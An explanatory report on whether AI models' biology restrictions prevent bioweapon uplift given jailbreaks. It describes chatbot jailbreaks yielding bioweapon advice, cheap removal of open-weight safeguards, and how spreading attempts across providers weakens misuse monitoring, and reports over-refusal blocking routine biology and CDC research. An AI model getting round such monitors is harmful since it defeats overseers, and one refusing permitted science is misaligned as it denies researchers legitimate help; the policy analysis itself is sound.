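# Whether restricting AI models' biology knowledge prevents uplift when jailbreaks exist

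## What is restricted, what counts as uplift, and what is disputed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about biology well enough to be useful to working scientists. Some of the same knowledge would also help someone make a biological weapon, meaning a pathogen or toxin for harming people. Such knowledge is called "dual-use". AI developers therefore restrict the help their models give with biology. They train models to decline certain requests, filter conversations, leave some material out of the training data, and offer the strongest versions only to vetted customers.

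Testers keep getting past these measures, usually with a jailbreak, which is an input that makes a model give content its developer meant it to withhold. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden questions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that researchers at the networking company Cisco had bypassed the filters of several major chatbots. *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (SFist, 2026) reported that in April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several products had given them detailed help. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

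Both sides may be right, because a tester who extracts a forbidden answer shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but not whether the answer would have brought anyone closer to a weapon. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who did some of the testing, found one chatbot's answers chilling. But he said in *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, a Financial Times report reprinted by The Irish Times, that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk.

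### Four kinds of restriction

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has sorted the safeguards by what they do. A jailbreak has to overcome a different obstacle in each category.

A developer can try to keep the knowledge out of the model through pretraining data filtering, which removes chosen documents, such as those on engineering pathogens, from the training text. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model never learned. Deciding what to remove is difficult, however. The Forum points out that knowledge of pathogens also helps a model assist with vaccines, and that dangerous abilities may emerge from combinations of harmless material left in. Later training can also put the knowledge back. Some developers of biological models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, have left out virology data. But Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University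 noted, in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), that third parties could train these models further on the omitted data while it stays public. She is one of more than 100 researchers who want governments to limit access to a narrow band of new pathogen data.

Unlearning has the same aim but comes after training. The developer alters a finished model so that it loses, or appears to lose, chosen knowledge. A jailbreak cannot recover knowledge that is gone, but it may bring out knowledge that the procedure only hid. The Forum warns that a modest amount of further training can sometimes restore hidden knowledge too.

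In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline requests reliably by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing. Jailbreaks defeat this kind of restriction most directly, because the knowledge is still in the model and the attacker needs only an input on which the training fails.

Safety classifiers are filters, separate from the model, that scan the user's prompts, the model's answers or the model's internal activity and block whatever they score as harmful. A jailbreak can defeat them, but it has to both get the model to answer and keep the filter from flagging the exchange. The filters slow responses and produce false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. Many developers also monitor accounts over time, so a user who succeeds once may still lose the account later.

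Trusted access reserves a less restricted model for users whom the developer has vetted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes. OpenAI announced one called Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026, which its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes as help for trusted developers who build defences against pandemics. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model. A jailbreak does not give someone an account, so it cannot reach a model that only vetted users have. The protection is weaker when the public and restricted products share one underlying model, because a filter then separates the public from the restricted abilities, and someone who defeats the filter may reach them. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain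 Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public Fable 5 and restricted Mythos 5 share a model in this way. The Irish Times reported that Fable redirects most biology and chemistry requests to an older model.

Few people in the field expect any one of these safeguards to be enough on its own, so developers combine them. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), a technical paper that combines several, cites benchmarks and audits in which each safeguard was insufficient by itself.

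How many layers of safeguards developers can use depends on how they release the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users reach it only through the provider's service, so the provider can filter requests, log them, vet customers and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), run the model privately and modify it. A downloaded copy keeps only the safeguards built into its parameters, without the provider's filters and account checks, and the user can try to train those safeguards away. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much of this training it can withstand before it fails. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, said her team found that removing safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and fairly trivial. She added that hosted models are not free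 of tampering either.

### Uplift, and the baseline it depends on

Uplift is how much using an AI model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and his co-authors, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, ask whether models let people "perform better than with internet-only resources". In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra defines uplift more broadly, as lowering technical, operational or motivational barriers to acquiring a bioweapon. Her definition would include a model that encouraged someone to try, even if it taught them nothing.

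Uplift is a difference between two conditions, so an experiment has to create both. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises how Anthropic did this. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The trial measures how much an unrestricted model improves written plans compared with internet resources alone. It cannot measure how much the safeguards reduce that uplift, because no participant had to get past them.

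Whether a model counts as providing uplift can depend on the baseline. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Marginal uplift has a stricter baseline, the best help the person could get otherwise, whether from the internet, books or another model. If a new hosted model helps a novice exactly as much as an open-weight model that anyone can download, its uplift may be large relative to the tools of 2021, but its marginal uplift is about zero and blocking it would prevent very little. A fixed baseline is still useful because if developers compare each model only with the last one, every release can look like a small step while the total help available keeps growing.

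OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that crosses the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, OpenAI treated its GPT-5 model as High even though it stated that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm.

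People also disagree about what counts as available without AI. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology observed in *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024) that much of what a chatbot offers already exists in laboratory guides, videos and scientific papers, which researchers write in detail so that others can repeat the work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for biological risk, told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that there is a stark difference between receiving a synthesised answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". In his view, public information can still be out of a particular person's reach. That seems plausible for a beginner but much less so for a specialist.

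### Three kinds of user

The novice has some technical education but no practice in the relevant work. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, relates to weapons that already exist and concerns significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", as quoted in *CB Threat Models*. OpenAI's definition is similar. Neither company means a random member of the public, and results about the general public may not apply to people with technical training, or vice versa. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

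A trained biologist can read the literature unaided and has worked in a laboratory, but a model may save them time or fill gaps outside their speciality. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, covers this end of the range. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold once described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the revised test is whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons. Anthropic calls the revision a clarification. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Batalis, quoted in Transformer, explains that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use a bioweapon.

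A state programme has experts, laboratories, money and time, and it can run and modify its own models. Guerra told RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state. Few people in the debate dispute this, so the argument is mostly about novices and trained individuals or small groups.

### From intent to attack

Even a perfect answer from a chatbot leaves most of the work undone. Batalis divides the path to deliberate harm into a planning and design phase and a physical execution phase. Someone must first form the intent and make a plan. They must then obtain money, materials and equipment, make the agent, test whether it works, put it in a form that could cause harm, and release it. The order is not fixed, because laboratory work involves failed attempts and returns to earlier steps.

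Information is one of these needs. Guerra called getting it out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Other safeguards apply later in the pathway. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA, for instance, screen their orders, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that screening is not mandatory and not every supplier does it. Making the agent also relies on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to judge why a laboratory step failed.

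A chatbot may matter beyond the planning stage, because a person can go back to it with questions at every later stage, including about why something went wrong. Götting told Transformer that most evaluations test help with designing and producing a pathogen, while the operational side of an attack is less well understood. Whether a model can supply enough of the missing skill in text is a factual question, but it is hard to study directly because, as Guerra told The Irish Times, "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon".

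### Three positions

People draw three conclusions from this. A reader could consistently accept different ones for different users, or for hosted and open-weight models.

The first position is that restrictions prevent serious harm. The best-known version of the worry behind it comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that few people have both the wish and the ability to kill on a large scale, and that a powerful model "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", as quoted in Transformer. If would-be attackers mainly lack ability, withholding it saves lives, and restrictions that stop most of them are worth having even though experts can bypass them. This position assumes that models give novices real marginal uplift and that most people who would misuse them are worse at jailbreaking, or less patient, than professional testers.

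On the second view, restrictions delay attackers and make misuse visible, but do little more. RAND describes layered defences as friction that helps to "detect, disrupt, or even deter" an attacker, and assumes that each layer may fail. Developers can see how people use the models they host. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported. The word "could" leaves the scientists' intent open. The argument is limited because a careful attacker can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model privately.

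The third position is that restrictions mainly burden legitimate science. An anonymous biologist argues this most forcefully in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, saying that safeguards like Fable 5's at release would block coursework and personal health questions and could slow the search for new therapies. The essay is an opinion piece and includes no count of blocked work. Digital Trends, however, reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. It also reports that OpenAI executives have resisted refusing large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Anthropic acknowledged in a notice to Fable users that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe work, and said this let it release stronger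 capabilities sooner.

This complaint is also an argument about security, as one small comparison illustrates. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher described putting a routine laboratory question to six models for a total of $4.59. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Anthropic's earlier Opus 5 answered, as did all four open-weight models, two of which produced the highest-graded reports. A single harmless question doesn't show how open-weight models compare on dangerous ones. But where they do match the hosted model, an attacker who is refused can switch to one about as easily and cheaply as this researcher did, while scientists who stay with the hosted service are inconvenienced every day.

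## How a barrier that can be broken may still reduce risk

How much harm a restriction prevents depends on how often people bypass it, how useful the model remains after a bypass, and what an attacker could have done without the model. For example, an attacker refused by a hosted model loses very little if a free model is just as good, but may lose a great deal if nothing else is nearly as useful.

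### What a restriction prevents

Suppose one type of attacker, such as a novice with a science degree, attempts one kind of attack. Let s0 be the chance of success with the next-best help, and s1 the chance with the unrestricted model. Let b be the chance that the attacker gets past the restriction, and q the share of the model's usefulness that remains after the bypass. A jailbroken model may answer less fully or accurately than an unrestricted one, which would make q less than 1.

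With no restriction, the attacker succeeds with probability s1. Under a restriction, an attacker who fails to get past it falls back on the next-best help and succeeds with probability s0. An attacker who does get past it gains only part of the model's benefit and succeeds with probability s0 + q(s1 − s0). Weighting these outcomes by 1 − b and b gives an overall chance of s0 + bq(s1 − s0). The restriction prevents the difference between that and s1, which is:

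(1 − bq)(s1 − s0)

Nobody knows the true values, so the numbers in these examples are invented. Suppose s0 is 1%, s1 is 3%, b is 0.6 and q is 0.7. Then bq is 0.42, and the restriction prevents 58% of the two-point gain, or 1.16 percentage points. The attacker succeeds 1.84% of the time instead of 3%.

| Invented case | s0 | s1 | b | q | Percentage points prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 3% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.16 |
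| Jailbreaks work more often | 1% | 3% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Every attacker gets through | 1% | 3% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| A free model raises the baseline | 2.5% | 3% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.29 |

Even if every attacker gets through, the restriction prevents some uplift as long as the bypass makes the model less useful. It prevents none only if b and q are both 1, or if the model adds nothing to the next-best help. The restriction loses more value when the free model in the last row is available than when every attacker succeeds at jailbreaking, although the safeguard itself has not changed.

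Attack tests estimate how often people can get past a model's safeguards, and gradings of jailbroken answers estimate how useful those answers are. Trials that give novices AI help estimate how much it raises their chance of success. Freely available models can raise the chance of success for people who don't use the restricted model. A news story about testers breaking into a chatbot is usually evidence only about how easily its safeguards can be bypassed.

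The formula gives the chance of a successful attack per attempt, so the restriction's benefit also depends on the number of attempts, which is unknown. A reduction of 1.16 percentage points prevents about one successful attack every nine years if there are ten attempts a year, but only one in roughly 860 years if there is one attempt a decade. Two people could agree on all four quantities and still disagree about whether the restriction is worth the research it blocks, because they expect different numbers of attempts or different death tolls.

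### Measuring against a moving baseline

The gap between s1 and s0 is the marginal uplift, which studies of misuse have often failed to measure. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step assessment for openly released models. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

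Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The biosecurity study among them lacked both an account of existing risk and evidence of marginal risk. The researchers concluded that such studies did not show an increase in risk on their own, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong. They also warned against assuming that a hosted model is safer because its provider can filter it, since the filters may be easy to defeat. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the alternatives.

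The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out that a strict marginal test, which counts only the risk each new model adds, can still miss total risk that grows in small steps. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects especially to developers judging each open-weight release against the previous one, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

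Restrictions also face a collective action problem. If two companies offer equally capable models, restricting only one would prevent almost nothing, because attackers would use the other. If both companies restrict their models, s0 falls and both restrictions begin to matter. A low value for one company's restriction is therefore weak evidence about what an industry-wide rule would achieve. It is much stronger evidence when the alternative is a model people have already downloaded, because no rule can recall it.

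### Where the formula is too simple

The formula describes one type of attacker, and averaging over several types can hide what a restriction does. For example, 100 would-be attackers, again with invented numbers, might include 90 novices and ten trained biologists. The unrestricted model raises each novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and novices get past the restriction 20% of the time. It raises each biologist's chance from 5% to 8%, and biologists get past the restriction 90% of the time. With q at 0.7 for everyone, the restriction prevents about 77% of the novices' expected successes and about 14% of the biologists'. The biologists account for just under half of all expected successes without the restriction and about three-quarters with it. A restriction could therefore work well against most potential attackers and still leave most of the danger in place.

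The formula also assumes that a person who fails to get through ends up where they would have been without the model. They might instead do worse, having lost weeks or an account, or they might give up. They might also do slightly better, if the model gave partial answers before a filter stopped it. A novice who does get through might not recognize that a jailbroken answer is wrong, act on it, and fare worse than someone with a textbook, which would make q negative.

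*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller calculation that uses amounts of time instead of single probabilities. The developer pays red-teamers to attack its safeguards by trying to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled after a given number of hours, and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer). It tests account bans separately and converts their effect into extra hours.

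The developer then estimates how a novice's chance of success grows with the time they put in, and how much time novices are willing to put in. Combining these estimates gives the risk with no model, with an unrestricted model and with a safeguarded one. The method is a proposal for a hypothetical developer, includes no measurements of real attackers, and relies on expert judgement for several inputs. It also estimates how much added risk remains with the safeguards in place, which is slightly different from how much risk they prevent. In the terms used here, the remaining risk is bq(s1 − s0), or 0.84 points in the starting case. A model that adds little to the next-best help can easily meet a limit on this remaining risk even if its safeguards prevent almost nothing.

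### Whether delay deters anyone

Critics of safeguards that can be jailbroken often compare the time a bypass takes with the time an attack takes. Suppose a competent person can get past a model's restrictions in ten hours. If the attack takes six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, the restrictions add about 1%. Someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory is very unlikely to abandon the plan because of such a short delay.

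Defenders reply that the least skilled and least patient people are the most numerous, so many may ask a chatbot an alarming question but few will persist after several refusals. Clymer and colleagues account for this in their method by estimating how much time novices will spend. The reply is plausible for everyone who might ever ask, but less convincing for the smaller group who would go on to attempt an attack. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that people who want to cause harm weigh benefits against drawbacks, and that for almost any purpose a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable than a bioweapon. If so, a little extra difficulty may turn a wavering person towards a weapon that cannot start a pandemic. But anyone who has considered the easier weapons and still wants a biological one is unusually committed, and ten hours will probably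 not put them off.

An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak spends the ten hours once and can then ask any question. If each new question needs a fresh bypass, fifty questions would take 500 hours, which might exceed the time the model saves. This is why Clymer and colleagues count requests fulfilled over time instead of recording whether anyone broke in. People can also share jailbreaks. Novices who could never devise one may find one online, so sharing can raise b for many people at once. The hypothetical developer in the paper responds by paying for reports of jailbreaks, buying them on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice, and retraining its filters every day. After release, b can therefore rise above or fall below the value measured beforehand.

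### Switching, signalling and complacency

A determined attacker can also switch to another model. This displacement is already in the formula, because the other model is part of the next-best help and raises s0. The restriction then sets the attacker back by the difference in quality between the two models, plus the trouble of switching. If the restricted model is well ahead, its restriction can matter a lot for as long as the lead lasts. If free models catch up within a year, the restriction provides at most a year's delay, and its value depends on whether governments and companies use that time to strengthen other defences.

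Some critics worry that refusals give information away. A person who asks twenty questions and gets eighteen answers has learned which two the developer considers sensitive. A refusal reveals very little about a particular question if the filter also blocks a lot of ordinary biology, but a filter that broad hinders researchers more than a narrow one would. Developers can reduce the leak by sending a whole area of biology to a weaker model, but legitimate users would get worse answers.

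Restrictions could also create a false sense of safety that leads governments or companies to neglect other defences. The formula leaves this out because it holds everything outside the model constant. In the starting case, the restriction cuts the chance of success from 3% to 1.84%. If neglect elsewhere then raised every attacker's chances by about 63%, the benefit would disappear, and any further neglect would leave the world less safe than if the model had never been restricted. This possibility is a reason to be honest about what restrictions achieve, but it would be a reason to remove them only if they were in fact displacing better defences.

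### Noticing the attempts

A provider that logs use may still catch someone the filter did not stop. Suppose an attacker makes 40 jailbreak attempts, and the provider has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one. The chance that all 40 go unflagged is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the provider has about an 87% chance of flagging at least one. Someone who gets through on the fortieth attempt counts as a success in b, even if the provider has already identified them.

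The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent. A monitor that misses one disguised request will often miss the next, because the attacker disguises them in the same way. Suppose half of attackers use a disguise that the monitor never recognises, while the other half have a 10% chance of being flagged on each attempt. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but the chance of flagging a given attacker at least once in 40 attempts drops to about 49%.

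Flags also accumulate on innocent people. A biologist who makes 1,000 harmless requests, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Providers therefore have to look for patterns and have staff review them, but an attacker can weaken a pattern by spreading the work across providers. In the earlier example of 40 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of being flagged, a provider that investigates only after two flags would investigate the attacker about 60% of the time. If the attacker splits the attempts equally among four such providers, the chance that any of them investigates falls to about 30%.

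*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary by RAND researchers in Homeland Security Newswire, describes attackers who work toward a weapon by probing different AI models, approaching several DNA suppliers and buying materials from separate vendors. Each signal looks ambiguous alone, and the pattern appears only when someone combines the records. No single company can do that, so the researchers call for a central system for sharing information. Such a system still could not detect what a person does with a downloaded model on their own computer, although it might detect their later purchases.

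### RAND's case for layers

The report behind that summary is the most developed recent argument for treating model restrictions as one defence among several. RAND (2026) published it in August and set out nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of products and customers for materials that could go into a weapon.
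- Two detect misuse, through real-time monitoring of AI models and the sharing of warning signs.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks, and attribution, which means working out who was responsible.

RAND compared what different types of attacker could do at each step from first idea to finished weapon, and looked for the points where each measure would make their work harder. RAND judged from this analysis that the nine measures together could meaningfully lower the risk, but nobody has tested the full set. It also cautioned that some of the measures will take years to build, and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

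Gene synthesis screening shows why a defence outside the model can be valuable. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the buyer learned from a jailbroken chatbot, a free model or a library, so they lower both s0 and s1, whereas a model restriction can only narrow the gap between them. Suppose screening stops half of all attempts that would otherwise succeed. In the starting case, it would cut the chance of success with an unrestricted model from 3% to 1.5%, and adding the model restriction would lower it to 0.92%. The restriction still removes about 39% of the remaining risk, but that is now 0.58 percentage points instead of 1.16.

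Screening has gaps in practice, because some suppliers skip it and it cannot stop anyone who doesn't need to order DNA. Lists of known dangers are another weakness. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* judged that static lists would be inadequate if novel organisms were easy to design, though it considered this well beyond the AI systems of the time. RAND noted in its podcast on the report that scientists have since used AI models to design entirely new viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, has called for "adaptive" screening.

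A supplier cannot easily tell from a sequence what its designer intended. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) proposed that design software keep a signed record of how each sequence was designed, in a form that reveals any later changes. They consider the technology mature, but they think it will be harder to decide who would run the system, share the burden fairly among researchers and find people able to review the records.

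Even with these gaps, someone who jailbreaks a model still needs physical materials, which gives defenders a chance to stop them. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that making a virus still requires access to the biology supply chain.

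These layers are not independent, though, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. If three independent defences each stopped half of all attackers, only one attacker in eight would get through. But skilled attackers are more likely to defeat all three, and the model can help them defeat the other defences. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, listed among the dangers for RAND that a model might help someone get around the controls on materials. A failure of the model's safeguards would then weaken the screening as well, which is a reason to keep restricting models on that subject even where the underlying biology is public.

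The formula also helps explain Guerra's judgement that model safeguards may stop a lone actor but will not by themselves slow a state. A state has its own experts and models, so s1 may be barely above s0, in which case b hardly matters. RAND's strategy against states relies on deterrence instead. Early detection and a fast response reduce what an attack can achieve, and attribution makes the attacker more likely to face consequences. Neither will necessarily discourage someone who doesn't care about being caught, but a fast response limits the damage whoever the attacker is.

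This judgement is in some tension with the disaster that RAND set out to prevent. According to the host of RAND's podcast, the report focuses on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has killed about seven million people by confirmed counts. States are best able to cause an event on that scale, and model restrictions affect them least. Restrictions most affect lone novices, whose chance of causing such an event may be close to zero with or without a chatbot. Guerra worries that AI will give more people the expertise they would need. Withholding knowledge could prevent a great deal of harm if the lack of it has held such people back, but much less if they have mostly lacked materials, practical skill or the wish to do it.

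## Past biological attacks and whether knowledge was the obstacle

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the most determined known attempt by a non-state group to produce biological weapons. It failed completely, and researchers disagree about how much of the failure came from a lack of knowledge.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its assets at more than $1 billion. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

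The Aum Shinrikyo cult ran candidates in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, then turned from surviving the apocalypse he had predicted to causing it. His followers tried to produce a bacterial toxin and later anthrax, and they released tonnes of material in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including members who were accidentally exposed. Sørensen's *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* cites a count of at least six attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. The cult had also been working on chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News.

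Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had paid more attention to the chemical programme because it had killed people. Bleek helped with the early stages of the interviews, so his account and Danzig's are not fully independent.

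### What an adviser could have fixed

Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never obtained a dangerous form of either organism. An adviser could have pointed this out, but the members may already have known. Two of them said the team knew its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain and hoped to make it lethal, which Bleek considers almost certainly beyond their ability. Better advice might have brought them closer to being able to do this, but an adviser could not have supplied a dangerous strain.

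The cult was also short of skill. Its lead biologist had done his doctoral work on viruses and had little practical feel for bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, at the launch of his report, that biological work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. An adviser would probably have caught some of the cult's cruder errors. The researchers discussed below disagree mainly about whether advice can replace the hands-on feel.

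Technical advice would have helped Aum Shinrikyo least with its poor management. The programme followed Asahara's whims, and members tended to lose interest when a technical problem proved hard. The cult released its toxin even though it had shown no ill effects in mice, so a group like this may well ignore a chatbot's warning too.

Secrecy made the other problems worse. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not revive the biological work until 1992. A chatbot cannot prevent arrests or raids, but it would let a secretive group get expert advice without recruiting someone who might inform on it. That advantage is smaller if the chatbot's provider keeps logs and reads them.

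Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, another would probably have stopped it. A single piece of information would therefore probably not have been enough, but an adviser who can help with several obstacles in turn is more worrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs five independent steps to succeed and a group has a 20% chance of managing each. Its overall chance of success is about 0.03%. An adviser who raised the chance for every step to 50% would raise the overall chance to about 3%, and one who did so for only three steps would raise it to 0.5%. Help with only some of the steps can therefore make an attack many times more likely to succeed, even though it would still very probably fail.

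The chemical programme succeeded because the cult persisted through repeated errors. Danzig's team also argued from this that terrorists need time for trial and error, and that this time exposes them to discovery. An adviser who shortened the process would help them even if they could eventually have worked everything out themselves. Asahara, however, concluded from his biologists' failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their effort.

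### A trained insider and a state programme

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, was solely responsible. Ivins died in 2008, before any court could test the case against him. If the FBI was right, one professional working alone killed people with anthrax, which Aum had failed to do despite its money and laboratories.

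Ivins had expert knowledge, years of practice and authorised access to secure laboratories. Aum lacked all three, so comparing the two cases doesn't show how much his knowledge alone mattered. His case does suggest that chatbot restrictions would do little against an attacker of this kind, who already knows more about his own speciality than he would need to ask. Expertise also did not produce mass casualties in this case. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in September 2026, points out that the gunman who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 killed about ten times as many people as the letters did, with no training from a terrorist group. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how many people the sender of the letters meant to kill.

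The Soviet Union had much that Aum lacked, but it still struggled to move production of an anthrax weapon to a new site. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how the Russian institute that designed the weapon sent instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon from the documents. Production took five years, and the staff learned what they were missing only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took three years of further experiments, and the result differed from the original design.

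Stepnogorsk is stronger evidence than Aum's failure that written instructions are not enough, because the factory had the right material, trained people and state backing. But it was trying to manufacture a weapon to a military standard, and a terrorist could settle for much less. The visiting scientists were also advisers of a sort, and their success shows that advice from people who understood the work helped a great deal, at least when they could watch the work in person.

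More recently, Islamic State tried to develop biological weapons without success. Sørensen reports that its chemical and biological programs employed hundreds of people and had a budget of more than $10 million a year, and that the group used chemical weapons dozens of times but never fielded a biological one. Bergen describes even the chemical weapons as crude. The group was fighting a war at the time, so poor security and disrupted supplies may explain these results as much as a lack of skill does.

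### The argument that skill cannot be written down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University researcher who studies weapons programmes, has made the fullest case that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that living organisms react to small changes in their surroundings, so people who work with them depend unusually heavily on experience.

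She starts with three kinds of knowledge that written instructions leave out. The first is the part of an experienced scientist's skill that is unconscious, which the scientist cannot write down because they don't know they have it. Other people pick it up by working alongside them for a long time, often without noticing. The second belongs to a team. No single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. The third is in how an organisation divides work and passes on lessons. Even complete instructions would need adjusting, because equipment, supplies and staff differ between laboratories.

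On this view, a chatbot's answer is one more set of written instructions. A novice cannot tell when it is wrong and does not gain the skill to carry it out just by having it. An expert can judge it better but still has to test it in the laboratory. In a 2012 article, Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in South Africa's programme and in Aum's, and argued that secrecy makes them worse because members of a covert programme cannot freely share what they learn. She therefore favours more effort on export controls and inspections, which disrupt a programme's attempts to gain expertise and to fit its parts together, and is wary of regulating each new technology on the basis of worst-case scenarios.

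The argument explains the Stepnogorsk case well. It explains Aum's failure less completely, because the group probably failed first at obtaining a dangerous organism. The argument is also hard to refute after the fact. When a team fails despite good instructions, an analyst can always call whatever was missing "tacit knowledge", but that label doesn't show whether a patient adviser could have explained it.

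### Brent and McKelvey's reply

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, that the tacit knowledge barrier is largely an illusion and that safety assessments that rely on it create a false sense of security. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they treat knowledge as tacit only while nobody can easily put it into words. They break what others call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that a model could give spoken or written guidance on each. They think developers should test their models on the resulting "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures.

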